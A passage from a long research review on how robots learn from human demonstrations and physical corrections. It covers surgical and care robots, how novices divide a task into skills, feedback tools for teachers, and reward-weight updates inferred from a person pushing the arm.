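They tested both on simulated people who steered a mobile robot across maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. In the main comparison, which used the discrete-set method, the robot saw 20 drives by each simulated person. When it assumed the wrong level of skill, its regret was about 100 times as high as when it estimated skill and preferences together. It could usually tell whether someone's skill was low, medium or high after about five drives, but it needed about 15 to learn their preferences.

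The hundredfold difference probably exaggerates the practical benefit, because the researchers deliberately gave the comparison robot a skill level from the wrong group, while the other robot's list always included the correct level. When they left the correct level off the list, regret was about six times as high. The optimisation-based method coped better with people whose skill level was not on the list, and after 40 drives its regret was about 40% of the discrete-set method's.

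They also used recordings of six real people, who had each drawn traffic rules for a simulated warehouse and then steered a robot through it once. One person took 176 steps and went the wrong way along their own roads 40 times. The robot estimated that this person had little skill but cared about the roads, and it planned a 110-step route with no wrong-way driving, which is the result the method is designed to produce.

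Another person stayed on their preferred roads for 86 of 148 steps. The robot inferred that this person didn't care about the roads and planned a route that never used them. The inference may have been right, but nobody could check it because there was no record of what the six people wanted.

The method would fail with the daughter. She uses A every time, so a robot that treats errors as randomness would detect none and rate her an expert at lifting people quickly. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues assume that the person and the robot share an understanding of what each action does, which she lacks. They also assume that the robot knows all the relevant features, which would have to include strain on the shoulders. Estimating skill is more useful with people who know how the task should go but have trouble steering the robot.

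Armstrong and Mindermann mention that other researchers have modeled a particular systematic error, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred it along with the person's preferences. That could work for the daughter if somebody had thought to include a false belief about lifting among the possible errors.

### Surgical robots and the people who taught them

A therapist could demonstrate the task instead of the user. Surgical robotics provides the best evidence on how robots learn from specialists, because surgeons already operate through robots that can record their movements.

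Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained a robot to clip and cut two tubes, which is part of a gallbladder removal. One policy looks at the scene and issues an instruction in words, and a second turns the instruction into movement. If something goes wrong, the first policy can issue a correction, such as an instruction to move the left gripper closer. The project page, also called *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before a correction redirects it to one. The robot completed the step without human help on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, which were outside the animal and new to the robot. This is a good result, but eight successes in eight attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

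*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training data for a gallbladder surgery robot, reports that two research assistants without clinical jobs recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them. One of the two recorded about 94% of the more than 18,000 demonstrations, which were performed on 34 gallbladders and lasted about 20 hours in all. Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* instead says that the robot learned from videos of surgeons at Johns Hopkins University.

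This is encouraging for the daughter, because a specialist may be able to teach someone else to give the thousands of demonstrations, at least for a narrow and well-defined task. But the assistants had a lot of help. The team divided the work into 17 short tasks and marked the correct starting positions in the operator's headset. They also excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, and knowing how to handle those cases is part of a surgeon's expertise.

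In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) found a way for surgeons to demonstrate without operating a robot. They attached small sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 attempts, totalling 135 minutes, at removing the appendix from four live rabbits. Most were rehearsals without the final cut. A robot that learned from these recordings was then tried on four other live rabbits and completed the operation in three. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one of its arms before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week.

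The robot had learned the movements, but the surgeon still had to decide when it should make them by telling it which stage the operation had reached. The researchers had trained a program to identify the stage from the camera images, but during the live operations its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time. They attribute this to a change of endoscope.

Copying a surgeon more closely didn't always make the robot safer, either. In simulations with an earlier set of recordings, Yee and colleagues let training change progressively more of the image-processing network. The policy's predictions moved closer to the surgeons' recorded movements, but the share of runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the entry port rose from 6% to 69%. Each version had only 16 runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

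### The shortage of specialists

There isn't much surgical data to learn from. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, note that for more than a decade the main dataset of surgical robot movements contained just three hours of demonstrations. Data is hard to collect because hospitals have to protect patients' privacy and get ethical approval, and because recording movements from commercial surgical robots is technically difficult. Nelson and colleagues combined recordings from more than 50 institutions into a collection of 780 hours, some of it simulated. That is still far less than the 10,000 hours used to train π0.

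They used the collection to train GR00T-H, a vision-language-action model for medical robots. It completed a full suturing test in 25% of trials, while every other model they tried scored zero. In a longer suturing sequence on animal tissue, it succeeded at 64% of the steps on average. More surgical data helped, but a robot that fails at more than a third of the steps isn't close to operating alone. When Yee and colleagues adapted GR00T-H to their appendix task, it never closed its gripper on the tissue in simulation.

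Specialists' time may become even scarcer. Nelson and colleagues cite projections that the United States will be short 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons by 2036. This shortage is one of the main arguments for surgical robots, but it would also leave fewer surgeons to teach the robots and more patients waiting for those surgeons.

Existing videos of operations could save some of that time. *SurgVIL* (2026) estimates from video how the surgeon's instruments moved and trains a robot on the estimates. Yee and colleagues put the position error of this approach at 6 to 12 millimetres. In their simulations, a depth error of 2.7 millimetres cut successful lifts of the appendix from 81% to 19%, so video may still be too imprecise for delicate work.

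Other researchers give the robot an assistant's job and leave the operation to the surgeon. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery (2026)* is about a robot that handles the thread while a surgeon sews. Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, built one that moves the camera. They taught it to recognise the stage of the operation and what each instrument was doing, used eye-tracking to model where surgeons look, and wrote experts' rules for moving the camera as a network of linked facts. They didn't train it to copy an assistant's movements directly. The robot controlled the camera throughout kidney removals in live pigs and gave a steadier view than human assistants.

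A surgeon can check written rules to see why the camera moved, which is hard with a policy that has only copied movements. The rules also contain some of the knowledge about when and why to act that demonstrations tend to leave out. But experts have to spend time putting that knowledge into words and labeling many images.

### Therapists, mannequins and real homes

Care robotics is at an earlier stage. *CRAB-H* (2026) describes OpenRoboCare, a dataset of 21 occupational therapists performing 15 everyday care tasks on mannequins. Lakshmipathy and Pollard (2026), in *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing*, recorded trained clinicians bathing real people, including the shape of the contact and the force of each touch. They used the recordings to design and control a soft robotic hand, but tested it on a mannequin. *RABBIT* (2024)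 takes the more direct route of building clinical experts' recommended practices into the movements of a robot that washes people in bed, and reports a trial with 11 participants.

A therapist could use any of these approaches to teach a robot method B, but demonstrations are harder to collect than in surgery because the patient is awake. Hansen and colleagues got hundreds of demonstrations from each gallbladder by using clips that didn't lock and scissors that didn't fully close. Nobody can lift a frail man out of bed hundreds of times for practice. A therapist could practice that often on a mannequin, but it wouldn't stiffen when frightened, push with its good leg or say that something hurts, as a patient might.

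The therapist also has not seen every home the robot will work in. In this home, the bed may stand against a wall that leaves no room for B as the therapist taught it. Moorman and colleagues plan to collect demonstrations over several visits to a home, with up to eleven groups of care tasks and six tasks in each. Because they are recruiting both professionals and relatives, their data could also show how differently the two groups teach, but they have no results yet.

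Even in a familiar room, the therapist can't demonstrate the father's wishes. He may want to do the last part of standing up himself, even if it takes five minutes, and he may hate having anyone touch his neck. His daughter knows these things, and he knows them better than she does, just as the wearer of an exoskeleton or an artificial leg can feel things that a specialist can't see. A robot that had learned only from the therapist could lift him safely every morning in a way he hates.

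## When the user knows the task but not how to show it to a robot

Suppose a therapist comes to the daughter's house and offers to teach the robot method B. She has lifted people this way for years and knows why it is easier on the father's shoulders. Her demonstrations could still be of little use, because giving them takes skills her training never covered. She has to steer an arm that isn't built like her own, and she may have to divide the lift into parts the robot can reuse when the bed or room is different.

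### Steering the arm

Six numbers describe a gripper's position and orientation, but many robot arms have seven joints. The extra joint lets the elbow swing while the gripper stays still. This helps the arm reach around obstacles, but a person guiding the gripper has to watch the elbow too.

Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, asked 27 people to guide a seven-jointed arm to buttons on a cardboard box. Some had no experience with robots and others had six years or more. One side of the box was easy to reach, but to reach the other they had to work the arm around the box in a tight space, and nobody told them how. Each person gave 54 demonstrations on each of two days.

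The researchers trained a model on each round of nine demonstrations and calculated whether its movements would reach the same nine buttons without a collision. They counted the demonstrations as high quality if the success rate was above a set threshold. Some people met this standard from the first session. Others met it only on the second day, after just practice and a request to think about what they had learned.

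Other researchers judge a demonstration by its own properties, such as how closely it matches the person's other attempts. Sakr and colleagues object that people can make the same mistake every time. Their own measure avoids this problem, but someone has to train and test a model to find out that the demonstrations were bad. The learning method may also be partly responsible for a low score. Success on the nine buttons predicted success on 49 new targets (correlation 0.85), but the new targets were on the same two sides of the box as the buttons, so this is weak evidence about other tasks.

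Experience with robots seems to matter, though not in every set-up. In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration* (2019), evaluators rated videos of robots that had learned from people with low, medium or high experience. The low-experience group's robots scored significantly below the high-experience group's, and the medium group's didn't differ significantly from either. *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* reports on 40 people who taught a robot over 200 sessions. Experts and non-experts taught in different styles, but style had no effect on how well the robot performed. Whether experience matters may depend on how closely the learning method follows the details of a person's movements.

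### Dividing the task

People can see when a robot's arm hits a box, but it is harder for them to see that they have taught the robot a task in pieces of the wrong size. *Investigating Strategies Enabling Novice Users to Teach Plannable Hierarchical Tasks to Robots* (Moorman, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a gardening task, in which a robot arm uses a scoop to mix sand, manure and lime in a bowl.

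The robot stores each separately recorded piece of a task as a *skill*. A skill has a precondition, which must be true before it starts, and an effect, which is true once it ends. It can also have constraints, such as avoiding collisions. To carry out a new task, the robot looks for an order in which each skill's effect satisfies the next skill's precondition, and then works out the movements. Roboticists call this *task and motion planning*.

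Suppose someone wants to teach the robot to mix one scoop of sand with one scoop of manure. The obvious way is to demonstrate the whole task at once. The robot then learns a single skill that puts one scoop of each in the bowl. It can repeat this skill to get four scoops of each, but it can't make a mixture of two scoops of sand and three of manure.

If the person records "pick and pour sand" and "pick and pour manure" separately, the robot can mix the two in any ratio. But it fails if somebody moves the sand. Neither the skill's precondition nor its effect includes the sand's location, so the robot scoops at the old spot and tips an empty scoop over the bowl.

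Separating picking from pouring works best. Picking up sand then has its own goal, a scoop with sand in it, and the robot can aim that movement at the pot's current position. Pouring starts with a full scoop and ends with the sand in the bowl. Moorman and colleagues call a skill *sufficient* if it changes the state of the task and changes the robot's contact with at most one object.

They checked this on a real arm with five sets of demonstrations. The robot attempted ten tasks, of which it had seen three.

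| How the person divided the task | Tasks solved out of 10 | What the robot couldn't handle |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous demonstration | 3 | New mixtures |
| "Pick and pour" for each material | 7 | Pots that had moved |
| Separate "pick" and "pour" skills | 10 | Nothing in this test |

### What people do without help

The first two of the Georgia Tech studies appeared in 2022 as *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration* by Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues. In the first study, 28 people with an average age of 21 guided the arm by hand. They could save any movement as a named skill and reuse it as often as they liked, so the equipment didn't stop them from dividing the task.

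The 28 participants first taught the same mixture three times, using two cups of sand and one of manure. Only 10 of them divided the task at all. The researchers then gave them tasks that should have made dividing more attractive. One round had a mixture of ten scoops of sand and three of lime, and another had three different mixtures with ingredients in common. People did not divide the task significantly more in one of these rounds than in the other.

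Finally, the participants read instructions on how to divide a task, with cooking eggs as the example. Of the 28 participants, 24 then divided the soil task, but only 7 did it well enough for the robot to handle moved pots. Most people still recorded "pick and pour sand" as one skill, even though they had been told clearly that the robot couldn't touch two objects in one movement. This was probably because it feels like one action when you do it yourself.

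The second study tried stronger kinds of help on 24 new people, who all first taught the robot without help. Half then read instructions for a similar task and, after the researchers moved the bowl and the sand, watched what the robot did as a result of their teaching. The other half watched a video of someone teaching a robot to touch blocks in a certain order. All 24 divided the soil task adequately only after the final step, in which they watched an expert teach parts of it.

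That is discouraging, because nobody can film an expert teaching every chore in every home. But the expert video always came last, after people had taught the robot twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Moorman and colleagues recognised this and designed the third study to examine the effect of experience directly.

This time 28 people taught the robot in four settings: packing a lunch box, setting a table, mixing soil and dispensing medicine. Each person went through the settings in one of four orders. After finishing each setting, they watched a video of the best way to divide its tasks, so the video could only help them in later settings.

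It did carry over. The quality of people's divisions rose significantly between the first setting and the second and stayed above its starting level, while teaching took less time. People who got soil mixing as their first setting did much worse at it than people in the second study who had watched an expert teach that task. Those who got it second or fourth did about as well as that group, to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result for those who got it third was inconclusive, which isn't surprising with seven people in each order.

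The third study doesn't show that practice alone is enough, because all participants also watched the videos. Experience of teaching people had no significant link with how well participants divided the tasks, so a therapist who trains students every year may have as much to learn about teaching robots as anyone else.

### Feedback while the person is teaching

An expert who watched each demonstration could point out its mistakes, but few homes will have one. *Teaching the Teacher*, a 2026 follow-up by Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues, tested whether software could do some of this job. Its 48 participants, 12 in each of four groups, had up to 40 minutes per task to teach a robot arm to mix soil and set a table. All of them could run what they had taught on the real robot. The first group had no other help, the second also had feedback from a language model, the third had previews in augmented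 reality, and the fourth had both.

Before touching the robot, people in the language-model groups wrote a list of the skills they planned to teach. The model, ChatGPT-4o, wrote its own list and used it to check theirs for mistakes. It could point out a missing skill, for example, or one as vague as "move up". When one participant listed only scooping and pouring, it advised splitting each into two skills, first moving into position and then scooping or pouring.

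The augmented-reality groups wore a headset that showed an animated robot in the room, performing the skill they had just taught. The headset could show up to four robots at once in different colours, each applying the skill to a different object. A person who had taught scooping from the sand bucket could check whether the same movement would work for the lime and the manure.

The researchers then ran everyone's skills on the real robot. In each setting it attempted two tasks that people had known about while teaching, two new tasks, and the two known tasks again with the objects moved. The scores are the average share of checkpoints the robot passed:

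| Feedback | Known tasks | New tasks | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot only | 33% | 18% | 6% |
| Language model added | 46% | 32% | 16% |
| Augmented reality added | 43% | 28% | 25% |
| Both added | 66% | 57% | 44% |

Across all tasks, people with both kinds of feedback did significantly better than each of the other groups. They also predicted their robot's performance more accurately than people who had only the real robot, which should help them notice when more teaching is needed. They spent longer teaching than people who had only the real robot or only augmented reality.

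The two kinds of feedback seem to have worked well together because people learned what to change from the model and saw why in the preview. One participant didn't trust the model's advice to split up actions because it came without a reason, but said that augmented reality "would prove to me why".

Even the best group's robots were far from reliable. They passed 56% of their checkpoints on average, but they may have finished far fewer than 56% of their tasks, because the scoring counted each stage of a movement separately. A robot could earn a point just by bringing its scoop close above the right bucket.

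The language model also commented on individual demonstrations, but people who used these comments more got no better results (the correlation was −0.02). The model received pictures from the start and end of the movement and a plot of the path in between, and it sometimes misidentified objects or described ones that weren't there. The researchers dropped the comments from their recommended system, but everyone who had language-model feedback could also use the comments, so the study never tested the recommended system by itself. Today's best models are well ahead of ChatGPT-4o and might give more useful comments.

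*Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025) proposes a different idea of what feedback should contain. In the study, 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes. They described in their own words what they wanted each set to teach, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned. One person meant to teach "different shapes and colors" but showed three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learned only about colours. The mismatch score was 0.5, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match).

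Teachers who got feedback based on this mismatch taught significantly better than those who were told only how well the robot was performing, or who got no feedback. This makes sense because you can see from a low score that something went wrong, but not which of your assumptions caused it. However, the task was a puzzle on a screen, which is much simpler than teaching a robot arm to work in a kitchen, and the robot's designers had listed in advance every idea it could learn.

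### Whether the person needs to divide the task at all

The language model in *Teaching the Teacher* had to write its own list of skills before it could check anyone else's. If its list is good enough to serve as a reference, the robot could use it and ask the person to demonstrate each skill in turn. The study didn't test this. The model also relied on the researchers' description of the objects and the robot's abilities, and a user at home would need to supply something similar.

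Software can also extract the steps from a demonstration afterwards. *ReSkill* (2026) describes an AI agent that developed a robot program after reading a single demonstration of each task to find the order of the stages, where to put each object and how high to release it. On two tasks with several stages, it first succeeded after 0.7 and 1.5 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for versions that started without a demonstration. On two simpler stacking tasks, the demonstration didn't lead to earlier success, and the best results with and without one were similar on all four tasks. For tasks like these, it seems that a person can let the software divide the task into steps, and sometimes doesn't need to demonstrate it at all.

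A vision-language-action model doesn't require the user to divide the task either, but it usually needs dozens of full demonstrations. Moorman and colleagues' study of care providers used a simpler learning method that can learn from a few demonstrations and adjust when objects move. They argue that large models may struggle to adapt to one person's preferences without much extra training. I expect users will have to divide tasks by hand less as planning software improves, but they will need to steer the arm well for as long as robots learn from people moving them.

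### What training can and can't supply

Training may help people who teach robots badly because nobody has shown them how. The best evidence for this comes from the study by Sun and colleagues, in which novices practised with visual cues. Robots that learned from their demonstrations lifted a prism-shaped block in 14% of attempts before the training and 75% after it. For a group that practised without the cues, the success rate went from 17% to 15%.

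The trained group was still better at teaching two months later, without any refresher. When both groups taught robots to pick up five kinds of fruit, the trained group's robots succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained group's. Training also helped in earlier studies of faster, more dynamic movements. *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021) reports that training 32 novices reduced the error in what the robot learned by up to 66.5%. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), guidance improved teaching quality by 79% on the skills people had trained on and 64% on others.

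Practice alone helped many of the people in Sakr and colleagues' button-pressing task, but it did not help Sun and colleagues' untrained group. This is probably because people could see when they had reached for a button clumsily. In the block task, every demonstration succeeded, so the novices had no sign that anything was wrong.

The kind of guidance matters too. Sun and colleagues gave another ten novices an augmented-reality system that warned them about problems such as collisions or moving too fast while they recorded. Their robots lifted the prism in only 20% of attempts. The warnings were about whether the robot could carry out the movement, whereas the training cues had taught people to move in a way the robot could learn from.

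Training takes time and expert work, but much of this is needed only once. Experts had to choose the path, grip and speed for Sun and colleagues' cues, and each trainee gave 90 practice demonstrations. The third Georgia Tech study took three hours per person and needed an expert video for each setting, though any number of people could watch the same videos. A few hours is a small commitment for a therapist who will teach robots regularly, but a lot to ask of a relative who wants to teach one task, especially if software will soon make part of the training unnecessary.

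It is also unclear how well the results apply to relatives and therapists. Georgia Tech recruited the participants in its first three studies through university mailing lists and campus advertisements, and their average age was between 20 and 23. The study of care providers by Moorman and colleagues would be a better test, but their August 2026 paper sets out only the design. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms in a home setting at Georgia Tech. One group will start with a training visit of practice tasks and expert videos, which the other will skip. Both groups will then make two visits with feedback from a language model, augmented reality and the real robot, and will choose their own tasks on the last visit. They will also have to describe those tasks to the language model, which will prompt them for details until it has enough to give useful advice.

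The trained group will have spent an extra visit with the robot, so its members might do better partly because they are more familiar with it. The researchers plan to adjust for this statistically.

None of these studies tested whether training can make up for not knowing the task. Everyone knows what it means to lift a block, and the people mixing soil had the recipe in front of them. Training could help the therapist a great deal because she has a good method to pass on. If the daughter took the same course, the robot would probably learn method A more reliably and be able to use it in more bedrooms.

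## Corrections by touch: what a robot infers from a push

The daughter and the therapist both had to perform the whole lift to teach it to the robot. Correcting a robot that can already attempt the lift takes less work, because either of them can push its arm at the point where something looks wrong and leave the rest of the movement alone.

Robots usually treat a person's push as a disturbance. The standard method, *impedance control*, makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path, so it returns to the path when the person lets go.

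In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) let the push change the plan as well. The push bends the next stretch of the path, and the robot then rejoins its original path. People who tried this on a motorised handle used less force and moved it better than with impedance control alone. But bending the path doesn't change the robot's goal, so the robot will make the same mistake at the next laptop. Losey and colleagues therefore treated a push as evidence that the robot has the wrong goal, and used it to update the reward function.

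### From a push to new weights

The robot measures the push as a set of twisting forces on its joints. It then estimates the path the person would have preferred by bending its own:

intended path = planned path + μ × A⁻¹ × push

Here the push is a list with the measured force at the current moment and zeros at all others. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the change to neighbouring points. Suppose the path has five points and the person pushes the middle one down by 20 centimetres. With the kind of matrix Losey and colleagues used, the points on either side move down by 10 centimetres and the two ends don't move. Without this spreading, the robot would infer that the person wanted a sudden dip at a single point.

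Next, the robot adds up the features along both paths and changes its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

The step size α sets how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose the arm is carrying coffee 0.40 metres above the table, which the user thinks is too high, and will pass 0.10 metres from her laptop. She pushes it down to 0.20 metres, but her hand also drags it sideways, to 0.07 metres from the laptop. If each feature is a single number for the whole path and α is 1, the weights change like this:

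| Feature | Planned path | Intended path | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

The lower weight on height makes the robot favour lower paths, as she wanted, but the lower weight on distance also makes it slightly less inclined to keep clear of the laptop.

Finally, the robot plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task. Because the weights apply everywhere, one push can change what the robot does in places where the person never corrected it. When Losey and colleagues simulated a robot moving past two obstacles, a push away from the first made the robot give the second more room too. In another simulation, a robot that updated its weights learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections, while one that only bent its path needed more than four.

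Losey and colleagues derive the update rule from the noisy-choice model, with the added assumption that people try to save effort. The exact probability of a push takes too long to calculate while the arm is moving, so they use an approximation that depends only on the planned path and the intended one. The robot then looks for the weights w that maximise

w · (change in features) − (distance from old weights)² / 2α

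The first term favours weights that rate the intended path far above the planned one, and the second keeps the weights from changing too much after a single push. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. In a simulation simple enough for a more complete calculation, the quick rule had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the fuller calculation, so it performed only a little worse.

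Ten people tested the method on an arm with seven joints. The arm carried a cup at an angle in one task, too high in another, and over a laptop in a third. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less contact time than one using plain impedance control, and it came closer to the desired behaviour. People rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot. They didn't find it more predictable, though, and one said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

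All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and they had to teach only one feature per task. The researchers chose the goal and showed everyone the desired path beforehand. The study therefore tested whether people can convey a goal by pushing, but not whether they would choose a good one.

### Changes the person didn't mean

Small side effects can add up. Suppose the weight on distance from the laptop starts at 0.10 and the user has to push the arm down four times, dragging it sideways by the same amount each time. The weight falls to −0.02, and the robot begins to favour paths close to the laptop. She then needs more pushes to undo what she taught it by accident.

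Losey and colleagues' remedy is to assume that each push is about only one feature. The robot picks the feature that changed most and updates only that weight. In the coffee example, that feature is height, so the weight on height falls by 0.20 and the weight on distance stays the same. A later push can update a different weight. The robot has to put all the features on a common scale before comparing them, because otherwise the change in a tilt measured in degrees would nearly always be a larger number than the change in a height measured in metres.

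The first simulated person tended to pull the robot's arm towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during 5.2 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.6 when it updated one weight at a time.

Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. When the height and the angle of the cup both needed correcting, the robot learned significantly better weights by updating one at a time. When only the height was wrong, updating one at a time made the robot better at leaving the angle alone, but it learned the height less accurately. This may be because some pushes meant to lower the cup changed its angle more than its height, so the robot updated the angle and ignored the information about height.

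In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. But they spent about as much time on corrections, and used about as much force, as with the other rule.

Both rules also treat every push as separate evidence, even though someone may push a second time just to fix a side effect of the first. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) presents a method that accounts for such connections between pushes.

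### Making a path better without knowing the best one

A correction can be useful even if the corrected path is still poor, as long as it is better than the robot's. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) built a teaching method on this idea, called *coactive learning*, in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. A user only has to improve on the trajectory the robot proposes and need not be an expert, which they define as someone who can demonstrate the best trajectory.

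In each round, the robot generates a set of possible paths, scores them with its current weights and shows the top ones in a simulator. The user can click on a better path further down the list or move one point of the top path, either by guiding the real arm by hand or by dragging the point on a screen. The robot then updates its weights with the same rule as for a push, with α set to 1. Users don't need to react quickly, because they can look at the path before the robot carries it out.

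Jain and colleagues prove that the robot can learn what the user wants even if nobody ever shows it the best path. Let g be the share of the possible improvement that the user achieves. If the robot's path is worth 2 to the user, the best path is worth 10 and the user's version is worth 4, then g is 2/8, or 0.25. If the user achieves at least this share on average, then after T rounds

average regret ≤ 2 × C × W / (g × √T)

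where C is the largest possible size of a path's list of features and W is the size of the user's true weights. The proof compares two quantities. Each time the user improves a path, the robot's weights move towards the user's true weights by exactly the amount the path improved. But the weights can grow only as fast as √T, because the robot always proposes the path it currently scores highest, so no correction can point further in the direction its weights already favour. The total improvement over T rounds therefore also grows only as fast as √T, which means that the average round must leave less and less to improve.

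To halve the bound, the user needs four times as many rounds. Someone with a g of 0.25 needs 16 times as many rounds as a perfect demonstrator to get the same guarantee. The guarantee still holds if users sometimes make a path worse, as long as they improve it enough on average. If they keep falling short, the bound gains a term that more rounds don't remove.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot's features can represent what the user wants, and it measures regret by the user's own scoring. If the daughter believes that method A is better for her father, coactive learning will bring the robot closer to method A.

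Jain and colleagues tested their method on 35 household tasks, such as pouring water or carrying it past a laptop, and 16 supermarket checkout tasks, such as moving eggs or a knife. Experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5. The scores below compare the rating of each method's favourite path with that of the best path available, so 1 is perfect. They are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, starting from scratch:

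| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planning without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Preferences written by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learning as if each correction were the best path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Coactive learning | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last two methods both learned from users' improvements, so much of the gap between them probably comes from how they interpreted those improvements. If a robot treats every corrected path as the best possible one, it collects contradictory examples as the user improves the path step by step.

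The robot also applied what it had learned to new tasks. It described objects by properties such as fragile, sharp or electronic, so a lesson about water and a laptop could apply to other electronics. On new tasks, a system trained on the experts' ratings did better at first, but coactive learning overtook it after about five rounds of feedback.

Five students then trained the checkout robot on ten tasks. On average they needed three clicks and two corrections by hand per task, which took about five and a half minutes. They relied more on moving the arm when the task was difficult. Two of them gave higher average ratings to paths the other students had taught than to their own. That could mean these two had trouble getting what they wanted, or just that the students wanted much the same thing.

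### What pushing the arm can't convey

A push changes one part of one movement, and the robot has to infer what it implies for the rest of that movement and for others. Often several explanations fit. Ngui, McBeth and Amato point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Updating only the weight of the feature that changed most limits the error, but that feature may still not be the one the person meant to correct.

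A person can't express every preference by pushing a robot's arm. If someone wants a cup on the table to stay away from the laptop, moving the arm doesn't change the distance between the two objects. Pushes are also a poor way to convey timing. Losey and colleagues write that preferences about the timing of a movement would need a different way of estimating the intended trajectory.

Ngui and colleagues suggest letting people give corrections by changing the scene. The robot repeats its motion while the person moves objects, for instance in augmented reality, until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the moved objects can explain the correction.

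The researchers tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup next to it that the robot could ignore. When they corrected the arm, every model they tried learned to avoid the area where the two objects had stood. When they moved the laptop instead, one model learned to avoid the laptop wherever it was, using a hand-built description of the arm's position relative to each object. The other models still did poorly. The researchers made all the corrections themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would find it natural to correct a robot by moving a laptop.

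### Pushes the robot can't explain

The update rule works only if the robot has a feature for what the person cares about. Suppose it has a feature for the cup's height above the table but not for the cup's angle. The user twists the robot's wrist to stop the coffee from spilling, which also lowers the cup a little. The robot can only interpret the correction as being about height, so it changes a weight that was already right.

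Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, found a way to detect this. The robot calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. If the user really wanted the cup lower, she would probably have pushed it more or less straight down. If she used much more force than she needed, she was probably trying to change something else. The robot turns this into an estimate of β, the reliability number in the noisy-choice model:

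β = k / (2λ × (effort used − least effort))

Here k is the number of joints, λ is how much people mind effort, and effort is the square of the force. For an arm with seven joints, a λ of 1 and a push with an effort of 10, β is 3.5 if the least effort that could have had the same effect was 9, and only about 0.4 if it was 1. With a fixed β, the robot could not tell these two pushes apart.

The robot then needs a way to judge whether β is low. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct particular features and used their pushes to find which values of β are typical when the robot's model includes the relevant feature and when it doesn't. The robot uses these values to estimate the probability that its model can explain a new push, and multiplies its update by that probability. If the probability is 10%, a push that would have lowered the weight on height by 0.20 lowers it by only 0.02.

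Another 12 people tried this on a real arm, with two tasks in which the robot's model included the feature they had to correct and two in which it didn't. Estimating β significantly reduced regret compared with a fixed β when the feature was missing, and did not significantly change regret when it was included. People also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β.

A robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't know what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues suggest it could stop and ask when its confidence is low. Other methods let the robot learn the missing feature or do without a list of features.

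The method can also miss the problem if a known feature happens to fit. Bobu and colleagues tested a version for full demonstrations by asking people to keep a cup away from their bodies, when the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also stayed clear of a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was trying to avoid the laptop. Giving the robot more features makes such coincidences more likely, because more combinations of features could fit.

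The robot also can't tell whether it lacks a feature for what the person wants or has a poor model of the person. A user with a tremor might push inefficiently every time, even when the robot has a feature for what she wants. The robot could then discount her corrections, although she may need it to respond to them more than most people do.

### When people step in

To correct a robot by touch, a person has to be in the room, notice the mistake in time and be able to reach the arm. The father could do it from his bed only if the arm came close enough and moved easily when pushed. Even a quick user may have to wait, because Bobu and colleagues' robot ignores new pushes until it has computed its response to the last one.

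People often correct robots late. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched an arm put blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour. It followed prepared paths and everyone got the full bonus, but participants thought that it was learning from them and that their bonus depended on its success. Even so, many waited until the motion was almost over to intervene.

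The moment when a person intervenes can help reveal the goal. Suppose someone stops the arm just as it turns away from the blue hole and towards the red one. That timing makes much more sense if the block belongs in the blue hole than if it belongs in the red one. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would intervene, given the robot's path and a possible goal. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the time of the intervention.

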